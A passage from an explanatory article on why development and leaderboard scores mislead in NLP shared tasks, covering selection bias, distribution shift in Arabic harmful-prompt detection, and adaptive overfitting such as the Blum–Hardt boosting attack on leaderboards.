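where σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. If the variants are equally good, h² is zero and the formula reduces to the one above. If 13 variants truly differ with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, as much as the noise on 160 texts, then h² is 0.5 and σ is 4.5 points. The winner's score is then 3.7 points too high, but the winner is also truly 3.7 points better than the average variant. So the team was right to pick it and would only be wrong to believe its score.

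Teams also filter their results in a less visible way, by keeping a change only if it seems to help. If a change makes a system one point worse and the measurement has a standard error of one point, the change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse* calculates that in those cases the measurement is on average 1.53 standard errors too high, so the change seems to gain about half a point. A team that tries many bad ideas will therefore adopt some of them because they raised the development score.

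More data shrinks all these errors. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026), which analyses several models tested on the same items, concludes that selection bias is mainly a problem of small samples. The bias builds up while the models are still competing for the lead and becomes negligible once one is clearly ahead.

### Why similar variants cause less bias

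The table above assumes that chance affects each variant's score independently, but variants in a shared task usually have a lot in common. They may be the same model with a different threshold or learning rate, and they are all scored on the same development posts. If those posts happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, which gives no variant an advantage over another. Only the posts on which the variants differ can make one look better than the rest.

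If every pair of variants has scores with correlation ρ, the bias becomes

bias = κ × SE × √(1 − ρ)

If two variants have the same accuracy p and match (are both right or both wrong) on a share η of the posts, their correlation ρ is given by 1 − ρ = (1 − η) / (2p(1 − p)). At 80% accuracy, independent variants would match on 68% of posts. If the 13 variants match on 90% instead, the bias on 160 texts falls from the 5.3 points expected for independent variants to 2.9.

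*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this kind of agreement among 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against 62% if their errors had been independent. By the formula above, this would cut the bias by about a third. Twenty variants from an automated search agreed on 97.5% of images, but their accuracy was 96.8%, so they would have agreed on 94% by chance alone. The bias would again fall by only about a third, because accurate models agree on most images even when their errors are independent.

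The protection can be larger in practice. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, examined a mistake in their own software, which searched for the best model for a table of data. It scored every candidate on the test data and reported the highest score. When they corrected this and recorded both versions of the score, the selection bias reached only 0.27 accuracy points, about a fifth of what a rough bound for independent noise predicted. They attribute the difference to the shared test rows, but part of it must come from the bound, which uses √(2 ln K) in place of κ (2.72 instead of 2.16 for 40 candidates). Even this small bias affected how often their software won. In one comparison on 104 datasets, it beat two rivals on 37.5% of them when it selected on the test data and on 32.7% when the same search selected on separate data.

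### One team in 22 languages

POLAR is a good test of this arithmetic because one participant reported both development and test scores for many languages. In *MKJ at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, Kianimoghadam Jouneghani (2026) tried between 4 and 13 models or combinations of models per language in Subtask 1, trying more where the first ones failed to beat a standard multilingual model. A replacement normally had to raise the development macro-F1 by at least two points, though a better balance of precision and recall could also justify it. The final system was also trained on the development posts.

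These are five of the results, with the sizes of the development sets from Naseem and colleagues:

| Language | Development posts | Development macro-F1 | Test macro-F1 | Change in points | Best test entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 159 | 0.740 | 0.710 | −3.0 | 0.761 |
| Punjabi | 100 | 0.830 | 0.768 | −6.2 | 0.826 |
| Hindi | 137 | 0.888 | 0.803 | −8.5 | 0.828 |
| Telugu | 118 | 0.856 | 0.889 | +3.3 | 0.905 |
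| Khmer | 332 | 0.670 | 0.711 | +4.1 | 0.774 |

In German, the specialised model GBERT beat the multilingual model by 6.95 points in development but finished 5.1 points behind the best test entry. Kianimoghadam Jouneghani calls this a "specialist trap" and takes the gap to the winner as a sign of overfitting. But that gap is between two test scores, so it doesn't show how inflated the development score was. The winning system combined three much larger language models and may simply have been better. GBERT's own score fell by 3.0 points, which is less than one standard error on 159 posts, and it still beat the organisers' test baseline of 0.686. The paper gives no test score for the multilingual model, so we can't tell how much of the 6.95-point lead was real.

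The Punjabi system, which averaged the predictions of three models and was chosen on just 100 posts, had a larger fall of 6.2 points. Kianimoghadam Jouneghani suspects that the combined models relied on words peculiar to the development posts. This seems unlikely, because the models had not trained on those posts when they received their development scores, so the posts could influence only which combination was chosen. At an accuracy of 83%, the standard error on 100 posts is 3.8 points, and picking the best of several candidates would add a few points of bias. Chance and selection bias together can explain the fall.

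In Khmer, the score rose from development to test, although the system was poor. It labelled 95.6% of the test posts as polarised, when 90.8% were. It scored above the 0.476 macro-F1 that calling every post polarised would have given, but the published scores imply that it found only about a third of the posts that were not polarised. If such posts were equally rare in the development set, there were about 30 of them. Finding 13 of these instead of 10 would raise macro-F1 by about five points, more than the score rose between the two sets. The rise may therefore be noise, and the paper rightly does not count Khmer as a success.

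Comparing scores across languages separates noise from selection better than looking at any one language. The paper gives both scores for 19 languages. The score rose from development to test in seven and fell in twelve, and the average change across all 19 was a fall of 1.9 points. The changes have a standard deviation of about 4 points. Sampling noise on 160 development and 1,452 test texts would produce about 3.3 points for accuracy, and somewhat more for macro-F1. Noise therefore explains most of the differences between languages, and the paper's separate reasons for Arabic's steady score and Italian's large drop may explain very little. But noise alone should average out to about zero. Selection among fairly similar candidates would produce an average fall like this one, although differences between the development and test posts could have contributed to it.

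### A lead on 116 texts

A team in a SemEval task on emotions ran into the same problem and retracted its conclusions. Li, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 11*, trained five versions of one language model to recognise emotions such as anger and fear in text. The English development set had 116 texts. These were the macro-F1 scores:

| Version | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|
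| Comparing pairs of texts | 0.839 | 0.819 |
| Standard training, many languages | 0.829 | 0.820 |
| Standard training, English only | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.817 | 0.827 |
| Preference training (SimPO) | 0.749 | 0.748 |

The version that compared pairs of texts ranked first in development but fourth on the test set. The average score of all five versions fell only slightly, from 0.812 to 0.808, so the test texts were not noticeably harder. Only the version that had led in development lost two points, as we would expect if it had ranked first by luck.

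Li and colleagues chose their submission based on the development scores and discovered the problem afterwards. They attribute it to the small size of the set and the rarity of some emotions in it, and they moved the development results to an appendix to avoid misleading readers. The development scores did correctly place SimPO far behind, by about seven points, and in a second track, on the intensity of emotions, the same version led on both sets. A set of 116 texts can reveal a bad system, but it can't reliably choose between good ones that are a point or two apart.

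### Do two halves of a development set agree?

A team can check for this before the test by splitting its development set in two and seeing whether the same systems do well on both halves. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) reports such a check in a competition on advertising in YouTube videos that children are likely to watch. The competition's three subtasks were to identify the type of offer, the product categories and the possible legal risks (Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues, 2026, *ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026*). OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 produced the labels after the organisers had reviewed samples and refined the instructions.

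The development set had 504 video segments from 154 channels. Steigerwald and colleagues divided it so that no channel appeared in both halves, because segments from one channel share vocabulary, products and habits of disclosure. They then scored the same 300 candidate systems on each half. If the scores reflected stable differences in quality, the leaders on one half should also have led on the other. The correlations between the two rankings were:

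- 0.06 for the type of offer
- 0.03 for the product categories
- 0.37 for the legal risks

These figures give a rough estimate of h², the share of the variance among scores that comes from real differences. The standard correction for a set twice as long is 2r / (1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves. On all 504 segments, real differences would account for about 11% of the variance in scores for the type of offer, 6% for the product categories and 54% for the legal risks. The candidates were probably too similar in quality to separate with so small a set, though it might still have been enough to distinguish a good system from a bad one.

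For the type of offer, the candidate that scored best on one half scored 0.267 macro-F1 lower on the other. A drop this large is possible because two of the five types make up 93% of the labelled segments, and the rarest occurs twice in 2,857. If a half contains all five types but only one of those two segments, a fifth of its macro-F1 depends on that segment.

For its third upload, the team used such a set to choose its system for classifying the type of offer. Of the four systems it submitted for this subtask, this one had the best development score and the worst test score, 0.534 against 0.594, 0.621 and 0.646 for the others. The team's systems combined the votes of nine models, and the third upload also introduced a rule that let rare types win with fewer votes. Steigerwald and colleagues can't separate the effect of this rule from the effect of the selection. Each upload after the first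 also drew on the test scores of the earlier ones, so the four results are not independent trials.

The same upload gives a cleaner comparison for the legal risks, because the team kept the voting models and only lowered the number of votes needed for a label from five to four. This raised the development score from 0.715 to 0.732, but the test score went from 0.651 to 0.648. The test difference is too small to show that four votes are worse, but the development gain of 1.7 points did not carry over to the test set. Oguntade reports a much larger loss of 10 to 15 points after threshold tuning in the POLAR subtasks with several labels.

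### Cross-validation is larger but not immune

Steigerwald and colleagues made most of their choices by cross-validation instead. They divided the 2,353 training segments into five parts and trained each model five times, each time testing it on the part it had not seen. They could therefore compare models on all the training segments, almost five times as many as in the development set.

A larger sample reduces noise, but a team can still choose settings by their scores on it. To isolate the effect of this selection, Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated random datasets in which the two classes did not differ, tuned classifiers on them by cross-validation, and measured the true error on independent data. No classifier can beat guessing on such data, so if the tuned ones consistently appear to in cross-validation,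 the tuning is responsible. They also tested a nested procedure, in which an inner loop chooses the settings and an outer loop measures the error on data not used to choose them.

The Nürnberg team's cross-validation was not nested. The team trained each model for up to ten rounds and kept the version that scored best on the held-out part. For the two subtasks with several labels per segment, it also tuned the thresholds on that part. It then averaged only the three best of the five results. Even if the parts differed only by luck, that average would be about half a standard deviation above the average of all five. In the second upload, the models' cross-validation scores averaged 0.872 for the product categories, 0.666 for the legal risks and 0.823 for the type of offer. The combined systems scored 0.820, 0.651 and 0.621 on the test set. Selection does not obviously explain a gap as large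 as the one for the type of offer, and Steigerwald and colleagues have no explanation for their weak result on that subtask. A rival scored about 0.85 on it, so a much higher score was possible on the same test segments.

Still, the chosen systems for product categories and legal risks were the best of 22 entries. The same researchers came first in all four subtasks of a German competition on harmful tweets. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) compares the cross-validation and test scores of six submissions in each subtask. The correlation across all 24 pairs was 0.95. In the subtask on tweets that call on people to act, the cross-validation score was 1.3 to 4.2 points below the test score for all six submissions. One likely reason is that the cross-validation score came from three votes per tweet, while the submitted systems used at least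 six.

Most of the 0.95 correlation between cross-validation and test scores comes from some subtasks being easier than others. Test scores were near 89 for calls to action and near 52 for types of violence, a gap that any sensible estimate would reflect. But a team needs to know which of its systems is best within one subtask, and for types of violence the correlation was −0.61. As the team added models that specialised in the rare classes, the cross-validation score rose from 51.6 to 66.3, while the test score fell from 53.4 to 51.1. The rarest class, the glorification of violence, had only 27 real examples in the training data, or about five per fold. If the team had chosen by cross-validation alone, it would have submitted the last system, which scored 3.7 points below its best on the test set.

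## What happens when the test set differs from the training data?

A system usually loses a few points between development and test because of luck and selection. It can lose far more if the organisers take the test posts from a different source than the training posts. In ArGuard's B1, the subtask on whether a prompt to a language model is safe, the winning system scored 0.984, but it scored 0.624 when its developers left out one extra source of training data.

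Test data can differ from training data through prior shift, source shift or other changes. In prior shift, harmful posts become rarer or more common, but posts within each class still resemble those in training. In source shift, the posts come from somewhere else, such as another platform, period or group of writers, so posts within a class look different too. Under prior shift alone, a model with a fixed threshold still misses the same share of harmful posts and flags the same share of harmless ones, and a simple formula can adjust its scores to the new class proportions. Source shift can change both error rates, and no general formula corrects for it.

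### Correcting a score for new class shares

Let π be the share of unsafe prompts in the training data and p the model's score for a prompt, assumed to be a calibrated probability that the prompt is unsafe. Bayes' rule, written in odds, gives

p / (1 − p) = π / (1 − π) × L

where L is how much more often such a prompt occurs among unsafe prompts than among safe ones. The odds therefore have a part that depends only on how common the classes are and a part that depends only on the prompt. If the share changes to π′ and nothing else does, L stays the same and the corrected score p′ satisfies

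p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

In B1, about 80% of the training prompts were unsafe, but only 49% of the test prompts were. The odds that a prompt was unsafe fell from 0.80/0.20 = 4 to 0.49/0.51 = 0.96, so the correction multiplies the odds of every score by 0.24. For a prompt with a score of 0.70, the odds fall from 2.33 to 0.56, which is a probability of 0.36, so its predicted label changes from unsafe to safe.

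A corrected score of 0.50 means odds of 1, which correspond to old odds of 4/0.96, or about 4.2, and an old score of about 0.81. A team can therefore keep the old scores and raise the threshold from 0.50 to about 0.81 (0.80 using the exact class counts). Changing the threshold does not improve the model itself.

The formula works only if nothing but the class shares changed. It also requires the new share, which a team can't calculate if the test labels are hidden. If the organisers announce the planned share, a team can set its threshold before seeing any test prompts, but that share may change. An early page for the task, ArGuard's *Task 2* (2026), listed a planned test set of 350 safe and 2,161 unsafe prompts, which is 86% unsafe. A team that corrected for that share would have lowered its threshold to 0.39, when it should have raised it. The later page, ArGuard's *Task B (Task 2): Textual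 Harmful Prompt Detection* (2026), gave no class counts and referred teams to the released data.

Labelled development data can mislead in the same way. In the meme subtask A1, 37.8% of the memes were hateful in each of the training, development and dev-test sets, so teams had good reason to expect the same share in the final test, but it was 29.6%.

A team could also read a random sample of the test prompts and label them itself. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the estimated share is about five points. Or it could work backwards from its own system's output. If the system flags a share h of unsafe prompts and a share f of safe ones, both measured on the development set, the share q that it flags in the test set should be

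q = h × π′ + f × (1 − π′), so π′ = (q − f) / (h − f)

Both methods are batch rules, since they use the unlabelled test set. The second also assumes that h and f do not change in the test set, which is true under prior shift but not necessarily under source shift.

If a leaderboard returns accuracy during the test phase, a team can learn what share of the test set is unsafe by labeling every item unsafe. Teams probably couldn't do this in B1, because ArGuard's *Call for Participation* (2026) scheduled the leaderboard for two days after the submission deadline.

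### Where the B1 test prompts came from

*ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset that supplied all the training and development prompts. Its annotators wrote harmful prompts in seven categories, in Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects, along with harmless counterparts. Even the safe prompts are therefore about sensitive subjects, such as whether being touched on a crowded bus counts as harassment.

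The organisers added prompts to the test set from a second dataset, *AraSafe* (Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly, 2025). For this dataset, 110 people asked Arabic language models questions about safety and other subjects, such as grammar, religion, family and sport. About 90% of the 12,141 labelled prompts were safe, and a typical one is about the family's role in supporting a child's identity. A classifier trained only on the first dataset had seen hardly any ordinary questions.

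It is unclear how many of the 7,809 test prompts came from AraSafe. Alam and colleagues report 5,981, including 4,810 safe prompts, but this can't be right because the whole test set contains only 3,958 safe prompts. The figure of 4,810 is also the exact size of the ArabicDialectSafety test split. The other 1,171 prompts are harmful, and the reported total is close to the 5,979 prompts in the test set for B2, the subtask on categories of harm. The breakdown therefore seems to describe the B2 test set, with the whole ArabicDialectSafety split mislabelled as safe AraSafe prompts.

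Subtraction gives a better estimate for B1. Its test set has 2,999 more prompts than the ArabicDialectSafety test split. The numbers for all five dialects are identical in both, and only Modern Standard Arabic grew, from 2,328 prompts to 5,331. The number of unsafe prompts in all of B1 is 19,218, and ArabicDialectSafety alone has 19,219. So the added prompts must have been safe, all or almost all of them:

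| Source of B1 test prompts | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicDialectSafety | about 960 | about 3,850 | 4,810 |
| AraSafe | about 3,000 | about 0 | about 3,000 |
| Both | 3,958 | 3,851 | 7,809 |

AraSafe supplied about 38% of the test prompts but three quarters of the safe ones. The organisers changed the class proportions and the source of the prompts at the same time.

For three entries in the middle of the B1 ranking, the accuracy and macro-F1 in the results table can't both come from this test set. REGLAT, for example, has an accuracy of 0.793 and a macro-F1 of 0.735, but with the test set's class counts, any system with that accuracy must have a macro-F1 of at least 0.78. The table may contain misprints, or the organisers may have scored these entries on different data.

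### How much of the drop was prior shift?

Zaghouani and colleagues trained MARBERTv2, a language model for Arabic tweets, on the same training data and tested it on their own test split, where it reached a macro-F1 of 0.95. It missed 79 unsafe prompts (2%) and wrongly flagged 64 safe ones (7%). If only the proportions of safe and unsafe prompts had changed in B1, both error rates would have stayed the same and the macro-F1 would have been about 0.96, so a threshold correction could have raised it by at most four points.

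The actual scores were much lower. The organisers' baseline got 0.592, and 15 of the 22 entries scored below 0.76. L3IA Morocco, which averaged three Arabic models of the same type as MARBERTv2, got 0.639. Prior shift alone can't explain this, so the models must have made many more errors on the AraSafe prompts.

Correcting for prior shift may still have helped. The team Dynamos used MARBERTv2 with a threshold corrected for the new class shares, together with an ensemble of similar models, and scored 0.863. This isn't a controlled comparison, and Alam and colleagues don't report where the team got the new shares. The correction could raise the score even though the formula's assumption fails, so a gain would be poor evidence that prior shift was the problem. For example, if a model gives an everyday question a score of 0.70 because its training data contained none, a threshold of 0.81 lets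 the question through.

A team's rank also depended heavily on how it handled the new prompts. L3IA Morocco came 19th in B1 and sixth in B2. The team dbilianos, which compared classifying the Arabic prompts directly with translating them into English first, came third in B1 and 15th in B2.

### 0.984 with AraSafe, 0.624 without

The winning system, which Khairallah and Zubiaga (2026), in *AK_QMUL at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, describe, is a fine-tuned version of Jais, an Arabic language model with 6.7 billion parameters. It sorts prompts into four classes (safe or unsafe, in standard Arabic or in dialect) and then merges these into safe and unsafe. Safe prompts in standard Arabic were the rarest of the four, so the team added 7,607 of them from AraSafe to the training data. The results on the official test set were:

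| System | Safe AraSafe prompts in training | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes | yes | 0.983 |
| Four classes | no | 0.624 |
| Four classes | yes | 0.984 |

Another team, Lattice AI, also scored 0.984, with five language models and a retrieval step. The next best entry scored 0.924.

Using AraSafe was within the rules. The organisers had named it as an example of permitted external data, and Khairallah and Zubiaga removed every prompt that also appeared in the test set. AraSafe has 10,883 safe prompts, so the team can't have removed more than about 3,300 for all reasons together, which fits the estimate in the table of sources. But removing exact copies still leaves prompts that the same 110 people wrote, on the same list of subjects, for the same project. The check for copies could also have shown the team how much of the test set came from AraSafe. Mubarak and colleagues had published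 the labels on GitHub in 2025, so any team could have looked up the answers to those 3,000 or so test prompts, though there is no sign that anyone did.

Khairallah and Zubiaga attribute the jump to class balance. They argue that without AraSafe, the model "carries the training prior" and so flags too many prompts. It flagged 6,426 of the 7,809 test prompts, though only 3,851 were unsafe. Adding the safe prompts reduced the unsafe share of the final training data from 80% to 57%, much closer to the test set's 49%.

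One reason to doubt this explanation is that the team had already weighted the training loss by inverse class frequency, which gives each of the four classes the same total weight. A model trained this way should behave as if half of its training prompts were unsafe, with or without AraSafe. The weights may have had less effect than theory predicts, which happens with large models, but the team reports no test of this.

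The number of flagged prompts also suggests that most of the errors were on AraSafe prompts. Together with the macro-F1 of 0.624, that number implies that the model without AraSafe missed only about 35 unsafe prompts but flagged about 2,600 of the 3,958 safe ones. If the model flagged safe prompts from ArabicDialectSafety at MARBERTv2's rate of 7%, it must have flagged about 85% of the safe prompts from AraSafe. Even if it had flagged every safe prompt from ArabicDialectSafety, it would still have flagged more than half of those from AraSafe.

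Estimating the new class share from the system's own output fails badly in this situation. The model flagged 82% of the test set. With MARBERTv2's error rates, the formula for π′ gives an unsafe share of 83%. A team relying on this estimate would have concluded that almost nothing had changed.

If class balance is not the main explanation, the model must have learned something from the added prompts that applied to the test prompts. It may have learned that questions about grammar or football are harmless. That would improve detection and be a large practical gain, because a filter that flags most ordinary questions is useless. Or it may have learned to recognise AraSafe prompts by their phrasing, common subjects or formatting. All the AraSafe prompts the team added were safe, as were almost all of those in the test set, so a model that recognised the source could have classified nearly all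 of them correctly by labelling them safe.

The published comparison can't separate these explanations. It shows that the AraSafe prompts made the difference and that the four-class design hardly mattered. But adding the prompts changed the class balance, the source and the range of subjects all at once, and the team ran each version with only one random seed. Three further experiments would help:

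- Raise the threshold of the system without AraSafe. If that recovers most of the loss, the model could already tell the prompts apart and only had the wrong threshold.
- Add 7,607 safe prompts from a third source in place of AraSafe. Mubarak and colleagues used ArabicQA, a collection of general questions, as safe examples for their own classifiers. If the score still reaches about 0.98, the model doesn't need to recognise AraSafe.
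- Test the winning system on the harmful AraSafe prompts, of which there are more than 1,200. A model that has learned to treat AraSafe as safe would let many of them through.

The dialect results are some evidence that the winner is a good detector in any case. None of the dialect test prompts seem to come from AraSafe, and the winner was more accurate than MARBERTv2 on all five dialects. On Moroccan Arabic, the hardest, it scored 93.6% against MARBERTv2's 87%. But Jais is a much larger model and was also trained on the development set, so the higher accuracy can't be credited to AraSafe.

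### When the labels change meaning

The harmful AraSafe prompts went into the test set for B2. AraSafe has its own categories of harm, so the organisers had to map them to the seven that teams had trained on. They relabelled "illegal activities" as bullying, "explicit content" as harassment and "other harmful content" as self-harm. Mubarak and colleagues' examples of these three categories are, in order, requests for a way to open a car without a key, the names of porn websites and ways to insult someone. A system that had learned the training categories properly would misclassify all three requests.

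Alam and colleagues acknowledge that some mappings were inexact, and told participants so after the competition. They write that this led systems to misclassify "a small number of test items", but the number may not be small. By subtraction, AraSafe supplied about 1,170 of the 5,979 test prompts in B2, including about 475 of the 908 labelled as bullying.

The winner's errors fit this closely. Khairallah and Zubiaga also won B2, with a macro-F1 of 0.790, but their system found only 44% of the bullying prompts. Its F1 for bullying was between 0.81 and 0.97 in the five dialects and 0.46 in standard Arabic, and they conclude that confusion between neighbouring categories is a problem of standard Arabic. However, all the AraSafe prompts were counted as standard Arabic. On the original test split, without AraSafe, MARBERTv2 had a macro-F1 of 0.91 in standard Arabic, as good as in almost any dialect,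 while the winner scored 0.70 in standard Arabic in B2. The mapping is therefore the more likely cause, and better modelling would not have fixed it.

### HatEval 2019

HatEval, a 2019 shared task on hate speech, showed that scores can collapse even when the class shares stay the same. Teams had to detect hateful tweets about immigrants and women, in English and Spanish (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019, *SemEval-2019 Task 5*). About 42% of the English tweets were hateful in both the training and the test data.

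The organisers' English baseline, a simple linear classifier based on word frequencies, scored a macro-F1 of 0.451. The best of the 69 entries scored 0.651 and the runner-up 0.571, but 51% of the entries failed to beat the baseline. Labelling the test tweets by coin toss would have scored about 0.50, which is higher than the scores of three quarters of the entries. In Spanish, the baseline scored 0.701 and the best entry 0.730.

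*Fermi at SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Indurthi, Syed and colleagues, 2019) describes the work of the winning team, which suspected that the development and test tweets had different distributions. In the paper's results table, the type of system the team submitted has one of the two lowest development scores, 41.5%, while the best alternative has 71.2%. The table probably describes a different version from the one submitted, so it doesn't show that the winning system did badly in development. A system would score exactly 41.5% by labelling every development tweet harmless, if the team weighted the F1 average by class size instead of counting classes equally, and a system that did this is unlikely to have won.

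*LT3 at SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Bauwelinck, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) reports a more reliable comparison. The classifier found 74.3% of the hateful tweets in cross-validation but only 6.8% in the test set. The paper attributes the misses to irony, ambiguous jokes between friends, metaphors and compound insults. These make a tweet hard to classify, but they don't explain the drop, because the training data contained such tweets too.

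The top three systems had the opposite problem. All three misclassified the same 569 test tweets, and 89% of these were harmless tweets they flagged. Basile and colleagues give the example of a woman who affectionately calls herself a "bitch".

A change in the source of the tweets is the most plausible explanation for the drop in English scores. The organisers collected most of the tweets between July and September 2018, but took most of the training tweets about women from two earlier competitions. Among the hateful English tweets about women, 65% targeted one particular person in the training data, compared with 81% in the test set. Yet the organisers describe the same reuse for the Spanish data, where scores fell much less, so the explanation is incomplete at best. Separate test scores for tweets about women and tweets about immigrants would have been a simple way to check it, but none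 of the three papers reports them.

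## How can repeated submissions fit the hidden labels?

A public score can stop reflecting performance on new posts even if the organisers take all their data from one source. The server calculates every score from the hidden labels, so every score reveals something about them. A team that uses these scores to design its next submission starts to fit its system to labels it has never seen, which is called adaptive overfitting. This can inflate the public score much more than the selection effect of keeping the luckiest of several variants.

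Suppose a team uploads labels for POLAR's 160 English development texts, then changes one label and uploads the file again. If the score rises, the new label is right, and if it falls, the old one was. This works for both accuracy and macro-F1, because correcting a label raises both. POLAR allowed 999 uploads, and the team would need about 160 to learn every label.

The team would gain little by this, since POLAR's ranking depended on a separate test set. It would have a meaningless perfect development score and 160 more labelled texts to train on, a 5% increase. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) identifies gaining these extra labels and discouraging rivals as motives for a deliberate attack. For an honest team, the main danger is fitting the labels without noticing and then submitting the wrong system. The danger is greater if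 the scores come from the test set itself, as in the ChildSafeAds competition, where the Nürnberg team used earlier test scores to guide its later uploads.

### Why the usual error bounds fail

If a team fixes its submissions in advance, there is a limit to how misleading the scores are likely to be. Suppose that the server scores k files of labels on n texts. The probability that the accuracy of at least one file differs by more than ε from what the same system would achieve on unlimited new texts is at most

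2k × exp(−2ε²n)

For a single file scored on 160 texts, this formula puts the measured accuracy within 10.7 points of the true accuracy with a probability of at least 95%. For 999 files, it puts all of them within 18.2 points with the same probability. The limit grows slowly because the formula only adds up each file's small chance of scoring far above or below its true accuracy.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) explains that this bound requires the choice of files not to depend on the hidden labels. Once a team has seen some scores, its next file depends on those scores, and so on the labels. Suppose it uploads 998 files and notes only whether each scored above 50%. Each of the 2⁹⁹⁸ possible patterns of answers could lead to a different final file. A valid bound would have to cover all these possible files, not just the 999 that the team uploads. With k that large, the formula allows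 errors of more than 100 points, so it no longer limits the error.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses the same counting argument to work out when reuse is safe. If everything an analyst has learned from the hidden data fits into b bits, it can lead to at most 2ᵇ different next steps. The fewer bits the server releases, the fewer possibilities the bound has to cover.

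### The boosting attack

Blum and Hardt designed an attack that shows how far the scores can go wrong. It needs no model and no understanding of the texts:

1. Fill many files with random labels, as if by tossing a coin for each text.
2. Upload them and note the accuracy of each.
3. Keep the files that scored at least 50%.
4. For each text, take the label that most of the kept files gave it, and submit the result.

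Here is a small example with six posts, where 1 means harmful:

| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 | Post 5 | Post 6 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden labels | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| File A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 6 |
| File B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 6 |
| File C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 6 |
| File D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Vote of A, B and C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 |

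The example is unusually favourable because no two of the kept files are wrong about the same post, but the principle also holds when errors overlap. A file that scored above 50% matches slightly more than half of the hidden labels. Its errors are scattered at random, so they tend to cancel out in a majority vote across many such files.

File D is useful too. It got only two posts right, so its exact opposite would get four right. Hardt (2017) published code for the attack in *Climbing a shaky ladder*. The code reverses every file that scores below 50% and includes the reversed version in the vote.

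Under POLAR's limits, a team could upload 998 random files and use its last upload for the vote. The calculation below is hypothetical and assumes that the server returned accuracy, although POLAR used macro-F1.

On 160 texts, the accuracy of a random file has a standard deviation of 4.0 points around 50%, and its average distance from 50% is 3.15 points. Once the team has reversed the bad files, each file is therefore right about 53.15% of the texts on average. For any one text, about 530 of the 998 votes should be correct, with a standard deviation of 15.8. The majority goes wrong only if the number of correct votes falls below half, or 499, which is two standard deviations lower. This happens for about 2% of texts, so the vote should reach an accuracy of about 98%. In general, the expected accuracy is approximately

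Φ(√(2k / (πn)))

where k is the number of random files and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the team discards the bad files without reversing them, the 2 in the formula becomes a 1. These are the results for 160 texts:

| Random files | Best single file | Vote, bad files discarded | Vote, bad files reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59% | 62% | 67% |
| 200 | 61% | 74% | 81% |
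| 500 | 62% | 84% | 92% |
| 998 | 63% | 92% | 98% |

The second column shows the selection effect alone. Picking the highest-scoring of 998 random files gives 63%, and going from 200 to 998 files adds only two points. The vote combines information from all the files, so its development score keeps rising as files are added. On new texts the vote would be right half the time, because the files contain no information about language or harm. Its development score would be 48 points too high, far more than the 18.2 points the bound allows for 999 files fixed in advance.

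The same attack would achieve almost nothing on POLAR's 1,452 English test texts. Even if the organisers had returned the accuracy of each of the five permitted submissions, a team could only have submitted four random files and then combined them by vote for its fifth. That would reach about 52% accuracy, which is lower than a working classifier would score.

With k submissions and a large test set of n texts, the gain over 50% accuracy is roughly 0.32 × √(k/n), so the attack needs many submissions relative to the number of texts. With a limited number of uploads, it still gains more than testing one label at a time. For 400 uploads and 4,000 hidden labels, the vote would reach about 60% accuracy, while testing single labels would reach about 55%.

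Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. As the number of submissions grew, the public score rose far above chance, while performance on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. The attacker didn't need to know which labels were public. The attack still works if each returned score is off by as much as 1/√n, where n is the number of scored texts. For 160 texts that is 7.9 percentage points, so rounding scores to whole percentages would not stop it.

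### Leaderboard feedback in the 2020 Jigsaw contest

Real teams upload the output of trained models, but they may also combine submissions according to their public scores. In 2020 Jigsaw, a Google company, ran a Kaggle contest on toxic comments in six languages. Most of the labelled training data was in English, so teams had little data for testing their systems in the target languages. About 19,000 of the 63,812 test comments (30%) determined the public score.

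Participants used this score heavily. Arseny Nerinovskiy, whose team came 73rd out of more than 1,500, told ITMO University that his team had made about 96 submissions and that the top ten had each made 300 to 400.

The third-place team averaged about 30 models from four families, with a separate weight for each family. In *Kaggle 3rd Place Solution*, Saifee writes that the team had no good data that its models hadn't already seen, so it chose the weights by intuition, experiment and "leader board feedback". This is a mild form of adaptive use of the hidden labels. With only four weights to adjust and thousands of comments to score, the team had little room to fit the public labels by accident.

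The team Lingua Franca used a method closer to the boosting attack, as *Jigsaw Toxic Comment Kaggle*, a set of notes on its solution, explains. The team sorted its earlier submissions by public score and looked at how the prediction for each comment changed from the worst submission to the best. If a comment's predicted toxicity tended to rise along with the public score, the team raised it further, and if it tended to fall, the team lowered it. With Δ for the average change between neighbouring submissions, a rising prediction became

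new prediction = (1 − αΔ) × best submission's prediction + αΔ

where α was a number between 1 and 2. In the notes' example, four submissions give a comment 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The notes put Δ at 0.2, which moves the prediction from 0.8 to 0.84 if α is 1. (The average of all three changes is actually 0.17, which would give 0.83.)

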